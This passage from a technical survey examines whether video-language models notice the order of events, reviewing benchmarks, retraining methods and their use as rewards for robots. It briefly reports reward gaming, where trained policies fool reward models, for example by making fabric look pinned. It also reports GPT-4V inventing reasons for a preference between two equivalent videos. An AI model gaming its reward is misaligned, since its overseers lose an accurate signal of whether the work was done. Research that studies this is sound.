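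A robot that installs the board first does nothing wrong, but it never produces the frame in which only the battery is in place. ORCA then multiplies the reward by p for the rest of the episode. Optimal transport ignores order, but it also penalizes this robot because the frame halfway through, with only the board in place, doesn't match the demonstration.

Several demonstrations can help show which steps must happen in order. Röfer and colleagues use the relative positions of objects in a handful of demonstrations to estimate, for each pair of steps, the probability that one depends on the other. They then reduce these estimates to a graph of required orderings. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) also infers such a graph, but assumes that the possible subtasks and a way to detect each of them are already known.

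The inference depends on how much the demonstrators vary. If five people each chose at random whether to start with the battery or the board, all five would choose the same order with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. If nine people in ten start with the battery out of habit, the probability rises to 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59 percent, so a habit could be mistaken for a requirement. One successful demonstration in the other order shows that the order was incidental, but no number of demonstrations in the same order proves that it was required. A written instruction can state the requirement with the word "then", which helps if the reward model's output depends on that word.

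## Do video-text encoders notice order? Test of Time and ActionBench

A reward can reflect the word "then" in an instruction only if its model connects the order of events in the text with their order in the video. Two 2023 studies tested this on pairs of videos or captions that differed in little besides the order of events, and most scores were close to chance.

### Circles in two orders

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023), in *Test of Time*, made 180 pairs, each a synthetic video and a caption such as "a red circle appears before a yellow circle". A model had to choose between the true caption and one with the two events swapped. In a second version, it had to choose between two videos for one caption. Coloured shapes might be too unlike the models' training videos to give a fair result, so they added a control task in which each video showed a single event. The table gives the percentage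 of correct choices.

| Model | One event, choosing captions | One event, choosing videos | Order, choosing captions | Order, choosing videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeFormer | 100.0 | 97.2 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| CLIP2Video | 100.0 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| VindLU | 98.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Frozen in Time | 97.8 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| CenterCLIP | 91.7 | 97.2 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| VideoCLIP | 87.1 | 66.7 | 51.1 | 48.3 |
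| CLIP4Clip | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.4 |

Random guessing on 180 two-choice questions would give a score between 43 and 57 percent about 95 percent of the time. Only one of the 14 order scores is outside that range, and it is below chance. CLIP4Clip also failed the control, so its order scores are weak evidence about whether it notices order. The other six models could match a single event with its description, at least when choosing captions, but could not match two events with a description of their order.

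An order-blind encoder should also score 50 percent. It gives a video of "red, then yellow" and a video of "yellow, then red" the same embedding, as does the version of MineCLIP that averages its frames. It then picks the same caption for both videos, which is right for one and wrong for the other.

### What a correct match requires

Let v_AB and v_BA be the embeddings of two videos that show events A and B in the two possible orders, and t_AB and t_BA those of the matching captions. The model gives both videos the right caption only if

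v_AB · t_AB > v_AB · t_BA and v_BA · t_BA > v_BA · t_AB

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

(v_AB − v_BA) · (t_AB − t_BA) > 0

So the video and text encoders both have to separate the two orders, and the two differences have to point in roughly the same direction. RoboCLIP's text encoder ignores word order, so the second bracket is zero for two instructions with the same words, however good the video encoder is. We can't tell from a chance-level score which of these conditions failed.

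A designer needs to test both "A, then B" and "B, then A", because an encoder that scores A-then-B videos higher whatever the caption would pass a test that used only the first instruction.

### Opposite verbs and reversed films

Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023), in *PAXION*, tested models on real footage with a benchmark called ActionBench. Its clips come from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, and from version 2 of Something-something, the small-action clips that Xie and colleagues had fed to I3D in reverse. In the antonym task, a model chooses between a clip's caption and the same caption with the opposite verb, such as "book falling like a rock" and "book rising like a rock". In the reversal task, it is given one caption and chooses between the clip and the clip played backwards. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 50.

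| | Antonym, Ego4D | Reversal, Ego4D | Antonym, Something-something | Reversal, Something-something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 53.6 |
| Singularity | 47.0 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| Humans | 92.0 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 |

The researchers produced the human figures themselves by judging 50 examples of each task. They scored 78 percent on first-person clips, which suggests that some of these clips look plausible whether played forward or backward.

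Only CLIP-ViP's result, 70.2 percent, is clearly above chance. Wording may partly explain it, because it is odd to say that a book rises "like a rock" whatever the video shows. Wording can't help in the reversal task, because both clips have the same caption.

As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the objects in the captions with random other objects. All three models did far better on this task, so unfamiliar footage does not explain their failure with actions. For one clip, InternVideo scored "book" clearly higher than "cellphone" but gave "falling" and "rising" almost the same score.

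### Why ordinary training leaves order out

Contrastive training lowers the loss

−log( exp(v · t) / Σ exp(v · t′) )

where v is a clip, t its caption, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. Suppose that the batch has 32 captions, that the right one scores 5 and that the other 31, about dogs, cars and so on, score 0. The loss is then 0.19, which is already low. The caption with the events swapped may score 5 as well, but it isn't in the batch, so it does not enter the formula and no update pushes its score down.

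If the swapped caption is added to the sum with a score of 5, the loss rises to 0.79. Lowering that score to 0 brings the loss back to 0.20, but the model can do this only by representing order. Bagad and colleagues therefore proposed that models need not learn a sense of time unless some negatives show the same scenes and objects. Retraining can test this proposal.

### Retraining with swapped events

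Their method, TACT, starts from VideoCLIP, which builds on features from S3D, the video network that RoboCLIP uses. It joins two clips from the same film into one and joins their captions with "before" or "after". Let T swap the two halves of a joined clip or caption, without playing anything backwards. The loss becomes

−log( exp(v · t) / [ Σ exp(v · t′) + α₁ exp(v · T(t)) + α₂ Σ exp(v · T(t′)) ] )

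The α₁ term adds the clip's own caption, with the events swapped, as a negative, and the α₂ term adds the swapped captions of the other clips. A second loss uses swapped videos in the same way as negatives for each caption. An optional term, with weight β, treats the swapped video and the swapped caption as a true pair. Each weight is either 0 or 1. A retraining run took one to three hours.

The table shows how often the model preferred the correctly ordered caption, in percent. "Joined clips only" means all three weights were 0. The last column repeats the test with circles and other shapes after TACT.

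| Training data | Typical gap between events | Before | Joined clips only | TACT | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 7 seconds | 48.1 | 46.5 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Charades-Ego | 13 seconds | 53.7 | 60.1 | 68.2 | 85.6 |
| Charades | 15 seconds | 47.1 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| ActivityNet | 59 seconds | 49.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 | 52.5 |

The TEMPO results fit the prediction well. In validation runs, all four settings without the clip's own swapped caption stayed at 49 to 50 percent, and all four settings with it reached 60 to 63 percent. The Charades results fit less well, because most of the improvement came from joined clips with ordinary negatives. Part of the problem may therefore be the captions, since a caption that describes a single event contains no order to learn, whatever the negatives are.

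Training on ActivityNet gave the best score on that dataset's own videos but barely beat chance on the shapes. Its two events are often a minute apart, and the objects and background may have changed completely in between, so a model can use the surroundings to locate each event. Bagad and colleagues tested this by sampling clips from Charades-Ego with different time gaps and found that the task became harder as the gap shrank, with a correlation of 0.92. Short gaps are common for household robots, which often perform both steps at the same sink within a few seconds.

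TACT's training captions used only "before" and "after", but the improvement carried over to the form "First …, then …". However, training with the swapped captions hurt results on MSR-VTT, a video search test in which order hardly matters. Models trained on TEMPO with these captions ranked the right video first 9 to 13 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 15 percent without them. Other encoders gained less from the same training on Charades. VideoCLIP, which takes 32 frames, reached 77.0 percent, while models that take 4, 8 and 12 frames reached 53.0, 54.1 and 57.5 percent. These models also differ from VideoCLIP in design, so the number of frames may not fully explain the gap.

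### Retraining with reversed films

Wang and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained a small module on top of them. Their training objective, DVDM (Discriminative Video Dynamics Modeling), adds two kinds of negatives to ordinary contrastive training: captions with the opposite verb, and the clip played backwards.

Wiping a table looks much the same played forward or backward, so the reversed negatives are useful only for some clips. An image-text model identified these by comparing the two halves of each clip. A clip was kept if its similarity to the caption changed by more than 0.003 between halves and the halves' average embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.95.

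The table gives the average over the four ActionBench tests, in percent.

| Encoder | Original | Module with ordinary negatives | Module with DVDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 51.3 | 67.7 | 85.9 |
| CLIP-ViP | 57.0 | 59.2 | 75.4 |
| Singularity | 48.9 | 55.3 | 73.5 |

For all three encoders, the harder negatives helped much more than extra training on the same videos. Ordinary negatives still raised InternVideo's accuracy on reversed Something-something clips from 48.3 to 71.0 percent, so its unchanged features must already have contained information about direction that its original scores did not reflect. CLIP-ViP's features apparently contained less of this information. Even with DVDM, CLIP-ViP reached only 56.9 percent on reversed Ego4D clips, and most of its gain came from the antonym task.

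The modules were also trained on the same two collections and the same two kinds of alteration as the test, which favours a high score and should be kept in mind when reading the 85.9 percent figure. When Wang and colleagues trained the full system on Something-something and applied it to a different collection, Moments in Time, it classified 21.6 percent of actions correctly, slightly below the original InternVideo's 23.3 percent.

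### Encoders since then

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, looked for where information about temporal order is lost. They froze several encoders and trained a small classifier on the output of each to decide whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The test videos show events, such as falls and explosions, for which people can easily tell the direction.

| Encoder | Correct |
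|---|---|
| V-JEPA, huge version | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA, large version | 85.0% |
| InternVideo2, before training with text | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with text | 49.5% |
| Image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | 50.7% |
| DINOv2, an image encoder | 50.0% |
| Humans | 89.2% |

Before CLIP-style training aligned it with text, InternVideo2 encoded whether a video was playing forward or backward. After that training, the classifier could still read the direction from the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond the 25th layer and was at chance by the last. A reward that compares the final embedding with a sentence would therefore use a layer from which the direction can no longer be read. This result agrees well with the 2023 explanation, though the test used reversed videos rather than swapped events.

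Other recent tests also find that encoders are sensitive to order, but only weakly. *GenState-AI* (2026) had LanguageBind, a video-text encoder, rank three generated videos by how well they matched a description. The right video came first in 69.5 percent of 154 cases, one with the wrong motion or action in 29.2 percent, and one with the wrong content in only 1.3 percent. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) tested newer models on the *Test of Time* data and found that text encoders often treat a caption as a bag of words. On real videos, the match between video and text got worse when captions listed the events in a different order, especially for the video encoders that matched text best.

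Retraining still works. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) adapted video-capable language models to search for videos, and improved their ability to find "opening a door" among clips of doors opening and closing. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) asked how much of such an improvement really depends on order. If retraining raises a score by Δ on normal clips and by Δ_rev on the same clips reversed, the share due to order is

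(Δ − Δ_rev) / 2Δ

For example, a gain of 10 points that turns into a loss of 5.4 on reversed clips has a share of 77 percent. The shares were 77 and 78 percent on two tests with opposite actions, and shuffling the frames removed the gain. On a third test the share was only 29 percent, so an improved score on a test of "temporal" understanding can come largely from something other than temporal understanding.

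### Reversed motion and swapped events

Playing a film backwards reverses every movement as well as the order of events, whereas swapping two events, as in *Test of Time* or ViSTa's permutation problems, leaves each movement running forwards. An encoder that detects only short movements can therefore pass a reversal test, because any short stretch of video shows whether a book is rising or falling. The same encoder can still fail to distinguish "knock, then enter" from "enter, then knock". A model that recognises events from still frames and tracks when each one appeared may distinguish those two orders but fail the reversal test.

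Reversal tests are relevant to goals such as opening or closing a drawer. Tests that swap events are better for goals defined by the order of events, because a robot that turns on the tap too early still moves normally.

In language models that accept video, the two abilities can differ widely. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduced the forwards-or-backwards videos that Han and colleagues later used. GPT-5 classified 56.1 percent correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9 percent, GPT-4.1 60.1 percent and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model 49.5 percent. Most models favoured the answer "forward", which GPT-4o gave for 87 percent of the clips. More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which scored 57.8 percent with low effort and 56.4 percent with high effort. GPT-4.1 reached only 60.6 percent when given every frame of the video.

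Several of these models do better when asked which of two actions came first or last. TVBench, a benchmark from *Lost in Time* (2024), includes such questions, and text-only and single-image models score near chance on it. Han and colleagues report both results in percent, and chance is 50 for each.

| Model | Forwards or backwards | Order of two actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 | 63.8 |
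| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 64.8 |
| Their own system, without reversed clips in training | 50.7 | 73.2 |
| Their own system, with reversed clips in training | 98.1 | 73.9 |

Their system combines a language model with InternVideo2 as it was before training with text. Training on forward and backward clips raised its accuracy on direction from chance to above human level, but improved its answers about the order of actions by only 0.7 points. With a different language model, the improvement was 4.1 points. The part that connects the encoder to the language model also had to preserve information about time. In a smaller experiment, accuracy on direction was 92.0 percent when all 16 time positions were kept separate and 78.8 percent when they were merged into four.

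Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, used reversed films as a training signal in a different way. They rewarded a model for an answer that resembled the correct one and also differed from its own answer to the reversed video:

r = sim(answer, target) + α(1 − sim(answer, answer to reversed video))

They switched the second term off for questions that reversing the video should not affect. Training with this term raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on their direction tests from 56.2 to 60.7 percent, while the same training without it lowered the average to 55.6 percent. The improvement depended on the contrast with a reversed video, as it had for the encoders in 2023.

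The improvement also extended to *Vinoground* (2024), which pairs two videos with two captions that describe opposite sequences of events. Its strictest score counts a set as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each video and the right video for each caption. A model that assigned scores at random would succeed 16.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 24.6 percent, and the new training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 16.4 to 27.2 percent.

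### Shuffled frames and newer models

An easier check is to shuffle the frames and see whether accuracy falls. *Video-Index* (2026) did this for 51 benchmarks with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that the models kept a median of 96 percent of their accuracy. Many questions about a video don't depend on order, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignore it.

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, separated the questions by type. On questions about the order of events, shuffling lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 30 percentage points and that of Molmo2, another open model, by 33. On questions that ask which action a video shows, it lowered each model's score by only one point. So these models use order when the question requires it, unlike the encoders of 2023.

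Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 get the order from different places, however. A language model receives each frame with a code for its position in the sequence. When Rahman reversed the frames but kept the original codes, Qwen3-VL described the reversed events, while Molmo2 described the original ones. A reward system built on Molmo2 would therefore depend heavily on correct codes.

Elsewhere the effect of order is small or hard to detect. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of very brief events, shuffling the frames lowered Qwen 3.6's score from 27.3 to 19.4 percent and Gemma 4's from 24.4 to 19.2 percent. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared true with shuffled order in 41 cases and found no clear advantage for either in 38 of them. On 105 questions about colliding objects, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1 percent correctly with the frames in order and 40.0 percent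 with them shuffled. With so few questions, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so a modest benefit from correct order could have gone undetected.

Some of the loss happens inside the language model. *Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models on forward and reversed clips. When the question depended on direction, the difference in activity grew through the middle layers and then shrank before the answer. In one example, a middle layer favoured the correct answer for the reversed clip, but later layers favoured a wrong one. Adding the difference back in the later layers improved answers about time in all three models without retraining.

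Models can also answer according to how events usually unfold instead of what the video shows. Rahman found that for six of seven models, 59 to 75 percent of the errors on reversed clips matched the answer for the forward version, compared with about 37 percent if the errors had been random. A judge with the same tendency might approve a robot that did things in the wrong order if people usually do them in the right order.

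Recognising events is also easier than ordering them. *STRAND* (2026) tested a system that first builds an explicit record of how objects move through a video. With Qwen3-VL-235B as its language model, the system scored 75.4 percent on questions about identifying events and 56.2 percent on questions about the order of two events. Used as a judge, such a system could correctly identify that the fork went into the sink and that the tap was turned on, but get their order wrong.

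## ViSTa: judging tasks made of up to eight steps

Most tests of temporal order use sequences of two events, but household chores often have more steps. Wybitul and colleagues built ViSTa in 2024 to measure how well vision-language models judge tasks of one to eight actions. It contains more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 come from ALFRED, a collection of recordings from a simulated home. More than 900 show real scenes, mostly the researchers doing similar tasks, and 53 show Minecraft. A task's level is its number of actions, so picking up an apple and putting it in a drawer is level 2.

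### Permutation problems and general problems

ViSTa groups its videos into small matching problems. The judge scores each video against every description in the problem, and the highest-scoring description counts as the judge's answer for that video.

In a permutation problem, the videos show the same actions in different orders. There are two videos at level 2 and three at higher levels. The orders are random, except that they have to make sense, so nobody puts down an object before picking it up. The pair of fork videos whose last frames differ is one such problem:

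| | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fork in hand, tap off | Fork in sink, tap off |
| After action 1 | Fork in sink, tap off | Fork in hand, tap off |
| After action 2 | Fork in sink, tap on | Fork in sink, tap off |
| After action 3 | Fork in hand, tap on | Fork in sink, tap on |

A judge that can't tell the order of events could still pass by recognising that the person is holding the fork while the tap is on, and working out which description leads to that state. Some permutation problems contain such clues because the orders have to make sense, so they are a little easier than a pure test of order.

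A general problem consists of one base video and eight others that share its first few steps or none. At level 2, four of the eight begin with the same action as the base video and four begin with a different one. If the base video shows someone opening a drawer and picking up a banana, another might show someone opening the drawer and picking up a knife, so recognizing the banana is enough to choose the right description.

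### Three judges

Wybitul and colleagues tested three models, each with a different input:

- CLIP embedded 32 evenly spaced frames separately, and the researchers compared the order-blind average with the embedding of each description.
- ViCLIP turned eight evenly spaced frames into a single embedding, which they compared with each description in the same way.
- GPT-4o received 16 frames and described each one in words. In a second conversation, which included these descriptions but not the frames, it matched every candidate summary to them step by step and then gave each summary a score from 0 to 5.

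The prompt instructed GPT-4o to give more weight to the kinds of action and their order than to naming the right object. Splitting the work into two conversations gave much better results than asking for everything at once. But if the first conversation omits a detail, such as that the tap is running, the second cannot recover it.

In an eight-action video, CLIP gets about four frames per action, GPT-4o two and ViCLIP one. Some errors on long videos may therefore come from missed actions rather than a failure to follow the order.

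### Results by number of steps

On permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP stayed barely above a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to fall after level 4 and by level 8 was about half its starting value. All three models scored higher on general problems, where CLIP and GPT-4o did about as well at level 8 as at level 2. The baseline is lower on general problems because it is right for only one video in nine, compared with one in three for a permutation problem with three videos.

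The decline with length is clearest in the simulated home, which has about 33 permutation problems per level. In the real-world videos, with eight per level, scores did not drop much as tasks got longer, but the results varied too much for firm conclusions. Wybitul and colleagues filmed each real-world task in one take but made the longer simulated ones by joining clips from different ALFRED recordings, so an object can change or jump between steps. They think that models with such low frame rates probably don't detect this.

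GPT-4o's remaining success at level 8 may require only a partial grasp of the order. Eight actions form 28 pairs, and a judge that gets the order of a single pair right can often rule out one or both of the wrong descriptions. A ViSTa problem includes at most two wrong orders, but a reward used in training must rule out many more. If all 40,320 orders of eight actions were possible, a reward that checked only whether the first action came before the second would accept half of them, and an agent in training could settle on any of these.

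### Why CLIP can do well without order

CLIP does well on general problems by recognising what is in the video. The number of frames and the size of the model mattered most in these problems. CLIP's score rose as it received more frames, presumably because each object was then more likely to appear in at least one. With eight frames, CLIP also did much better than ViCLIP, and Wybitul and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's larger size.

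A benchmark made only of general problems would therefore have ranked an order-blind model above a video encoder and made the order-blind model appear able to follow eight-step tasks. To avoid this, a test needs wrong answers that contain the same actions as the right one. *InstrAct* (2026), a newer set of tests built from instructional videos, includes 2,000 questions of this kind, each with the correct caption and two or three others that reorder its actions. They are included because a model that ignores the order of actions in a caption may pass the other tests in the set.

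### Scores that need a set of videos

The ViSTa results use standardised scores, not the models' raw ones. For video v and description k, let s(v, k) be the raw score. The first step turns the scores for each video into shares that add up to 1:

p(v, k) = exp s(v, k) / Σᵢ exp s(v, i)

The second step subtracts the mean μₖ of description k's shares across the videos and divides by their standard deviation σₖ:

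z(v, k) = (p(v, k) − μₖ) / σₖ

Suppose that a model prefers description A for both of two videos, although the second shows B.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Standardised A | Standardised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of A | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| Video of B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | +1 |

The raw shares give the right answer for one video, and the standardised scores give it for both. Standardising removes a general bias towards one description and keeps only the differences between videos. Wybitul and colleagues found that standardising greatly improved the models' performance. Leaving the tested video out of the mean and standard deviation made no meaningful difference.

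An agent in training does not supply a balanced set of videos that show all the alternatives, but a designer could record one in advance and use it to fix μₖ and σₖ. For a single instruction, standardising with fixed values would not change the ranking of the agent's episodes, so a model that can only pass ViSTa with standardisation might still rank episodes usefully. The values do matter when a fixed threshold decides whether an episode passes. Computing them from the agent's own recent episodes could make a failure look like a success. For example, three failed episodes with shares of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 would get standardised scores of −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

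Nobody trained an agent in these experiments. The videos show people or simulated agents carrying out planned tasks, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that no one thought to film. Training usually takes place in a simulator, and all three models did worse on simulated videos than on comparable real ones. In one small comparison, all three made no mistakes on nine real videos of someone picking up an object from a cluttered table, but each made at least one mistake on close simulated copies.

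### Outcomes that look alike

A single action can also be a process goal if success and failure look the same afterwards. To heat an apple in ViSTa, the agent puts it in a microwave, turns the microwave on, waits, and takes the apple out. In another video, the agent puts the food in without turning the microwave on. Heating leaves little or no visible trace, so the judge has to detect whether the microwave was running. CLIP and ViCLIP recognised objects well but did poorly on such tests of actions. GPT-4o did acceptably on simple actions in the simulated home but much worse on heating and cooling.

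Another set of 18 close-up videos shows someone pinning two pieces of fabric together, or only seeming to. In the failures, the pin slides under the fabric, goes through only one piece, or goes through both and comes back out. A robot could check whether the pieces are attached by tugging at them, but the judge has only the video. This matters for training because a robot could learn to make fabric look pinned without pinning it. Wybitul and colleagues note that policies have already fooled reward models that see a single frame.

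The third kind of look-alike outcome depends on which object is which. Several similar potatoes, tomatoes, avocados or chopsticks lie in a row, a person moves them around, and the judge must determine whether the object that started leftmost is leftmost again. A robot would face this problem if it had to serve the one bowl without nuts from three that look identical. Most of these sets have only four videos, so a judge that guesses at random would get all four right one time in 16.

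Liu and Lee (2026) ran larger tests in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, using videos they made of three identical cups or cards that swap places five times. The models had to say where the ball or the chosen card ended up. All the existing models they tested scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34 percent. They also examined an older benchmark of real shell games, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 percent. Some of the benchmark's clips use transparent or visibly different cups, and others contain no swaps. On the clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent.

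Some newer models can solve short games by reasoning in text before they answer. Ye, Xu and colleagues published these results in November in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would again score 33%.

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 32 | 35 |
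| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 91 | 99 |

The shell games show each swap as a single image, which may be easier to read than continuous movement. That could explain why GPT-6 Sol did better with 50 swaps of shells than with 16 swaps of cups.

The model has to combine each swap with the result of the one before, and with a fixed number of layers it can do this only a limited number of times before it answers. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer later for every two additional swaps, and after about ten swaps no layers were left. Reasoning in text avoids the limit because the model can write down the position after each swap. RecurrentVLM, which Ye and colleagues built from the same Qwen model, instead feeds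 the output of each attention layer back into that layer's memory after every group of frames. It keeps the latest position but loses some detail about earlier moments. That may be enough for a goal that needs only a little memory, such as one bit for whether the fork went in before the tap opened, but it is less suitable for a judge that has to explain an early mistake.

Written reasoning helps only if the model identifies the swaps correctly. Liu and Lee found that Gemini 3 Pro often produced a coherent list of swaps that did not match the video. It often produced a long list even when nothing moved.

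### Models as critics of robot behaviour

An earlier attempt to use video models as general critics ran into the same kind of error. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied robots that reach their goal in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors sharp end first or squashing the bread they pick up. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them filmed with a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot's gripper. From these they built 114 test cases, each with two videos of the same undesirable behaviour, one video of the task done well, and a list of what had gone wrong.

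GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, received up to 30 frames and the instruction, and had to name anything undesirable, harmful or risky. It found 69 percent of the problems that people had listed (recall), and 62 percent of its criticisms described a real problem (precision). Both figures cover only the videos with problems. It also criticised nearly all the videos of good behaviour.

A reward would depend on how often each kind of video passes without criticism, which follows from the published accuracies:

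| Critic | Good videos that pass | Bad videos that pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4V with perfect fact-checking | 98.2% | 21.9% |

If every video that passed received a reward of 1, GPT-4V's judgments would thus have given bad behaviour a slightly higher average reward than good behaviour. Gemini 1.0 Pro passed more good videos than bad, but it found only 18 percent of the listed problems.

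Of GPT-4V's 262 criticisms of bad videos, 116 misdescribed what the video showed, by far the most common type of error. In the fact-checking experiment, people told the model which of the events it had mentioned were absent. Precision rose to 98 percent and recall fell to 63 percent, because the model tended to delete a faulty criticism instead of correcting it. When Guan and colleagues replaced the video with a written account, GPT-4 located and explained the problem in 110 of 114 cases. This task was easier because the relevant events were already picked out in the accounts, but the result suggests that GPT-4V struggled mainly with perceiving events rather than with understanding what people dislike.

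Comparing videos worked better in that GPT-4V preferred the good video to the bad one 96 percent of the time. But when both videos showed the same problem, it always gave a made-up reason to prefer one. It did the same in 96 percent of cases when one good video was a mirror image of the other. A reward learned from such comparisons could separate good from bad at first, but once most of the agent's episodes were equally good, the comparisons would mainly add noise.

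Guan and colleagues also tried the critic on a real robot arm in five tasks. A language model wrote the arm's control program, GPT-4V generated a critique from a video of the result, and the language model revised the program. Turning the scissors around took one round of criticism, and reducing the force on the bread took about five. In a task with a spoon in a jar of pasta sauce, the critique included the sauce dripping on the counter but not the need to wait for it to drip back into the jar. The revised program moved the spoon along a different path but still didn't make the robot wait. The experiment used written advice to revise programs, so it didn't test the critic as a numerical reward.

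### Procedural tests of newer models

No published study appears to have scored a newer model on ViSTa, so its results describe models available in 2024. Newer models have had mixed results on similar tests from 2026.

The weakest results come from medical training. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 examination videos of students performing resuscitation, operating a defibrillator and ventilating a patient with a bag and mask. Models graded 33 steps using the physicians' grading form, which covers both order and technique. Agreement on steps was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two physicians reached 0.73, GPT-5.2 reached 0.05 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.02. Cutting the videos into one clip per step raised the best model's kappa only to 0.08. Huang and colleagues conclude that models fail to track how each action changes the situation.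 But since models also failed on single-step clips, much of the difficulty may be in judging technique, such as how a student handles a device.

Cooking videos gave better results. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave Qwen3.5 a numbered list of steps and asked it to divide a video into those steps and mark any mistakes. On five recipes, its average error detection accuracy was 84.1 percent, compared with 79.7 percent for the best system trained on labelled videos of the same tasks, but it was three points less accurate than the best trained system on omitted steps. On a second collection with 24 recipes, it came within three points of the best trained system. Wrong order is one of seven kinds of error in that collection, but the average does not show how well the model detects it. Adding information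 about which steps depend on which did not help, apparently because one early misjudgment then affected the rest.

Other researchers already use a model to grade order directly. *WorldGuide* (2026) generates videos of tasks and has Gemini 3.5 Flash compare them with a list of steps. The instructions accept a different order for steps that do not depend on each other, such as installing the battery and the circuit board. The order score is

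100 × (steps that respect their prerequisites) / (steps carried out)

and is zero if the video shows no steps. A second score gives the percentage of required steps whose effect is visible. As a reward, the order score would need this second score beside it. An agent that completed one step with no prerequisites out of five and then stopped would have an order score of 100 and a completion score of only 20.

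## Reward models trained to measure progress

Graders of this kind need someone to write a list of steps. A successful video provides a rougher measure of progress without such a list. If a robot completes a task in T frames at a steady pace, about t/T of the task is done at frame t, so a model can learn to output a progress score without anyone grading the video. An agent trained on these scores receives feedback at every step, and the score may depend on everything since the start of the episode. For an ordered goal, the score must also be lower when the right events happen in the wrong order, but successful videos contain no examples of this.

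### Scores for growing prefixes

*Video-Language Critic* describes a reward model from 2024 that scores a growing prefix of the episode, meaning everything from the first frame to the present one. Let S(t) be the score of the first t frames against the instruction. Training combines ordinary contrastive training with a ranking loss, which for each successful video is proportional to

Σ max(0, S(t) − S(t+1))

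If the prefixes score 1, 3, 2 and 4, the sum is 1, because the score falls once, by one point. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a sum of zero, but so does a constant score, so the model has to learn which videos match which instructions from the contrastive part.

The developers rejected two designs that work well for searching video collections. The first averages the frame embeddings. Reversing a video doesn't change this average, but the developers point out that it should usually change the reward a lot. The second embeds the video and the text separately and compares the results, as RoboCLIP does. They found that the video embedding then loses too much information about whether the robot completed the task. Their model feeds the frame embeddings, in order, and the instruction embedding into one transformer, which outputs the score directly.

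The last two designs, the joint transformer and separate embeddings, were compared on 19 scenes. Each scene had several attempts that reached for different objects, and the model had to give the correct attempt the highest score. The joint transformer was right 80.0 percent of the time and separate embeddings 60.0 percent, though the gap shrank to about 4 points when training used the failed attempts differently. Adding the ranking loss raised the joint transformer's accuracy from 80.0 to 88.4 percent, a gain of less than two scenes. The test measures whether the model recognises the right object, so it does not show whether the joint transformer also uses the order of events.

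The main experiment used 40 Meta-World tasks for training and six unseen ones for testing. The table gives success rates in percent, measured at the point in training where a hand-written reward would have solved the task. All agents also received a large reward for success.

| Reward model | Two easy tasks | Four hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 58 | 79 |
| LOReL | 57 | 60 |
| RoboCLIP | 46 | 51 |
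| LIV | 30 | 63 |
| Voltron | 18 | 35 |
| R3M | 2 | 24 |
| Success reward only | 39 | 42 |

Video-Language Critic averaged 72 percent over all six tasks, compared with 59 percent for LOReL, 50 percent for RoboCLIP and 41 percent for the success reward alone, with uncertainties of around ten points. LOReL came second even though it receives only the first and latest frames, so these tasks evidently require little knowledge of what happened between them.

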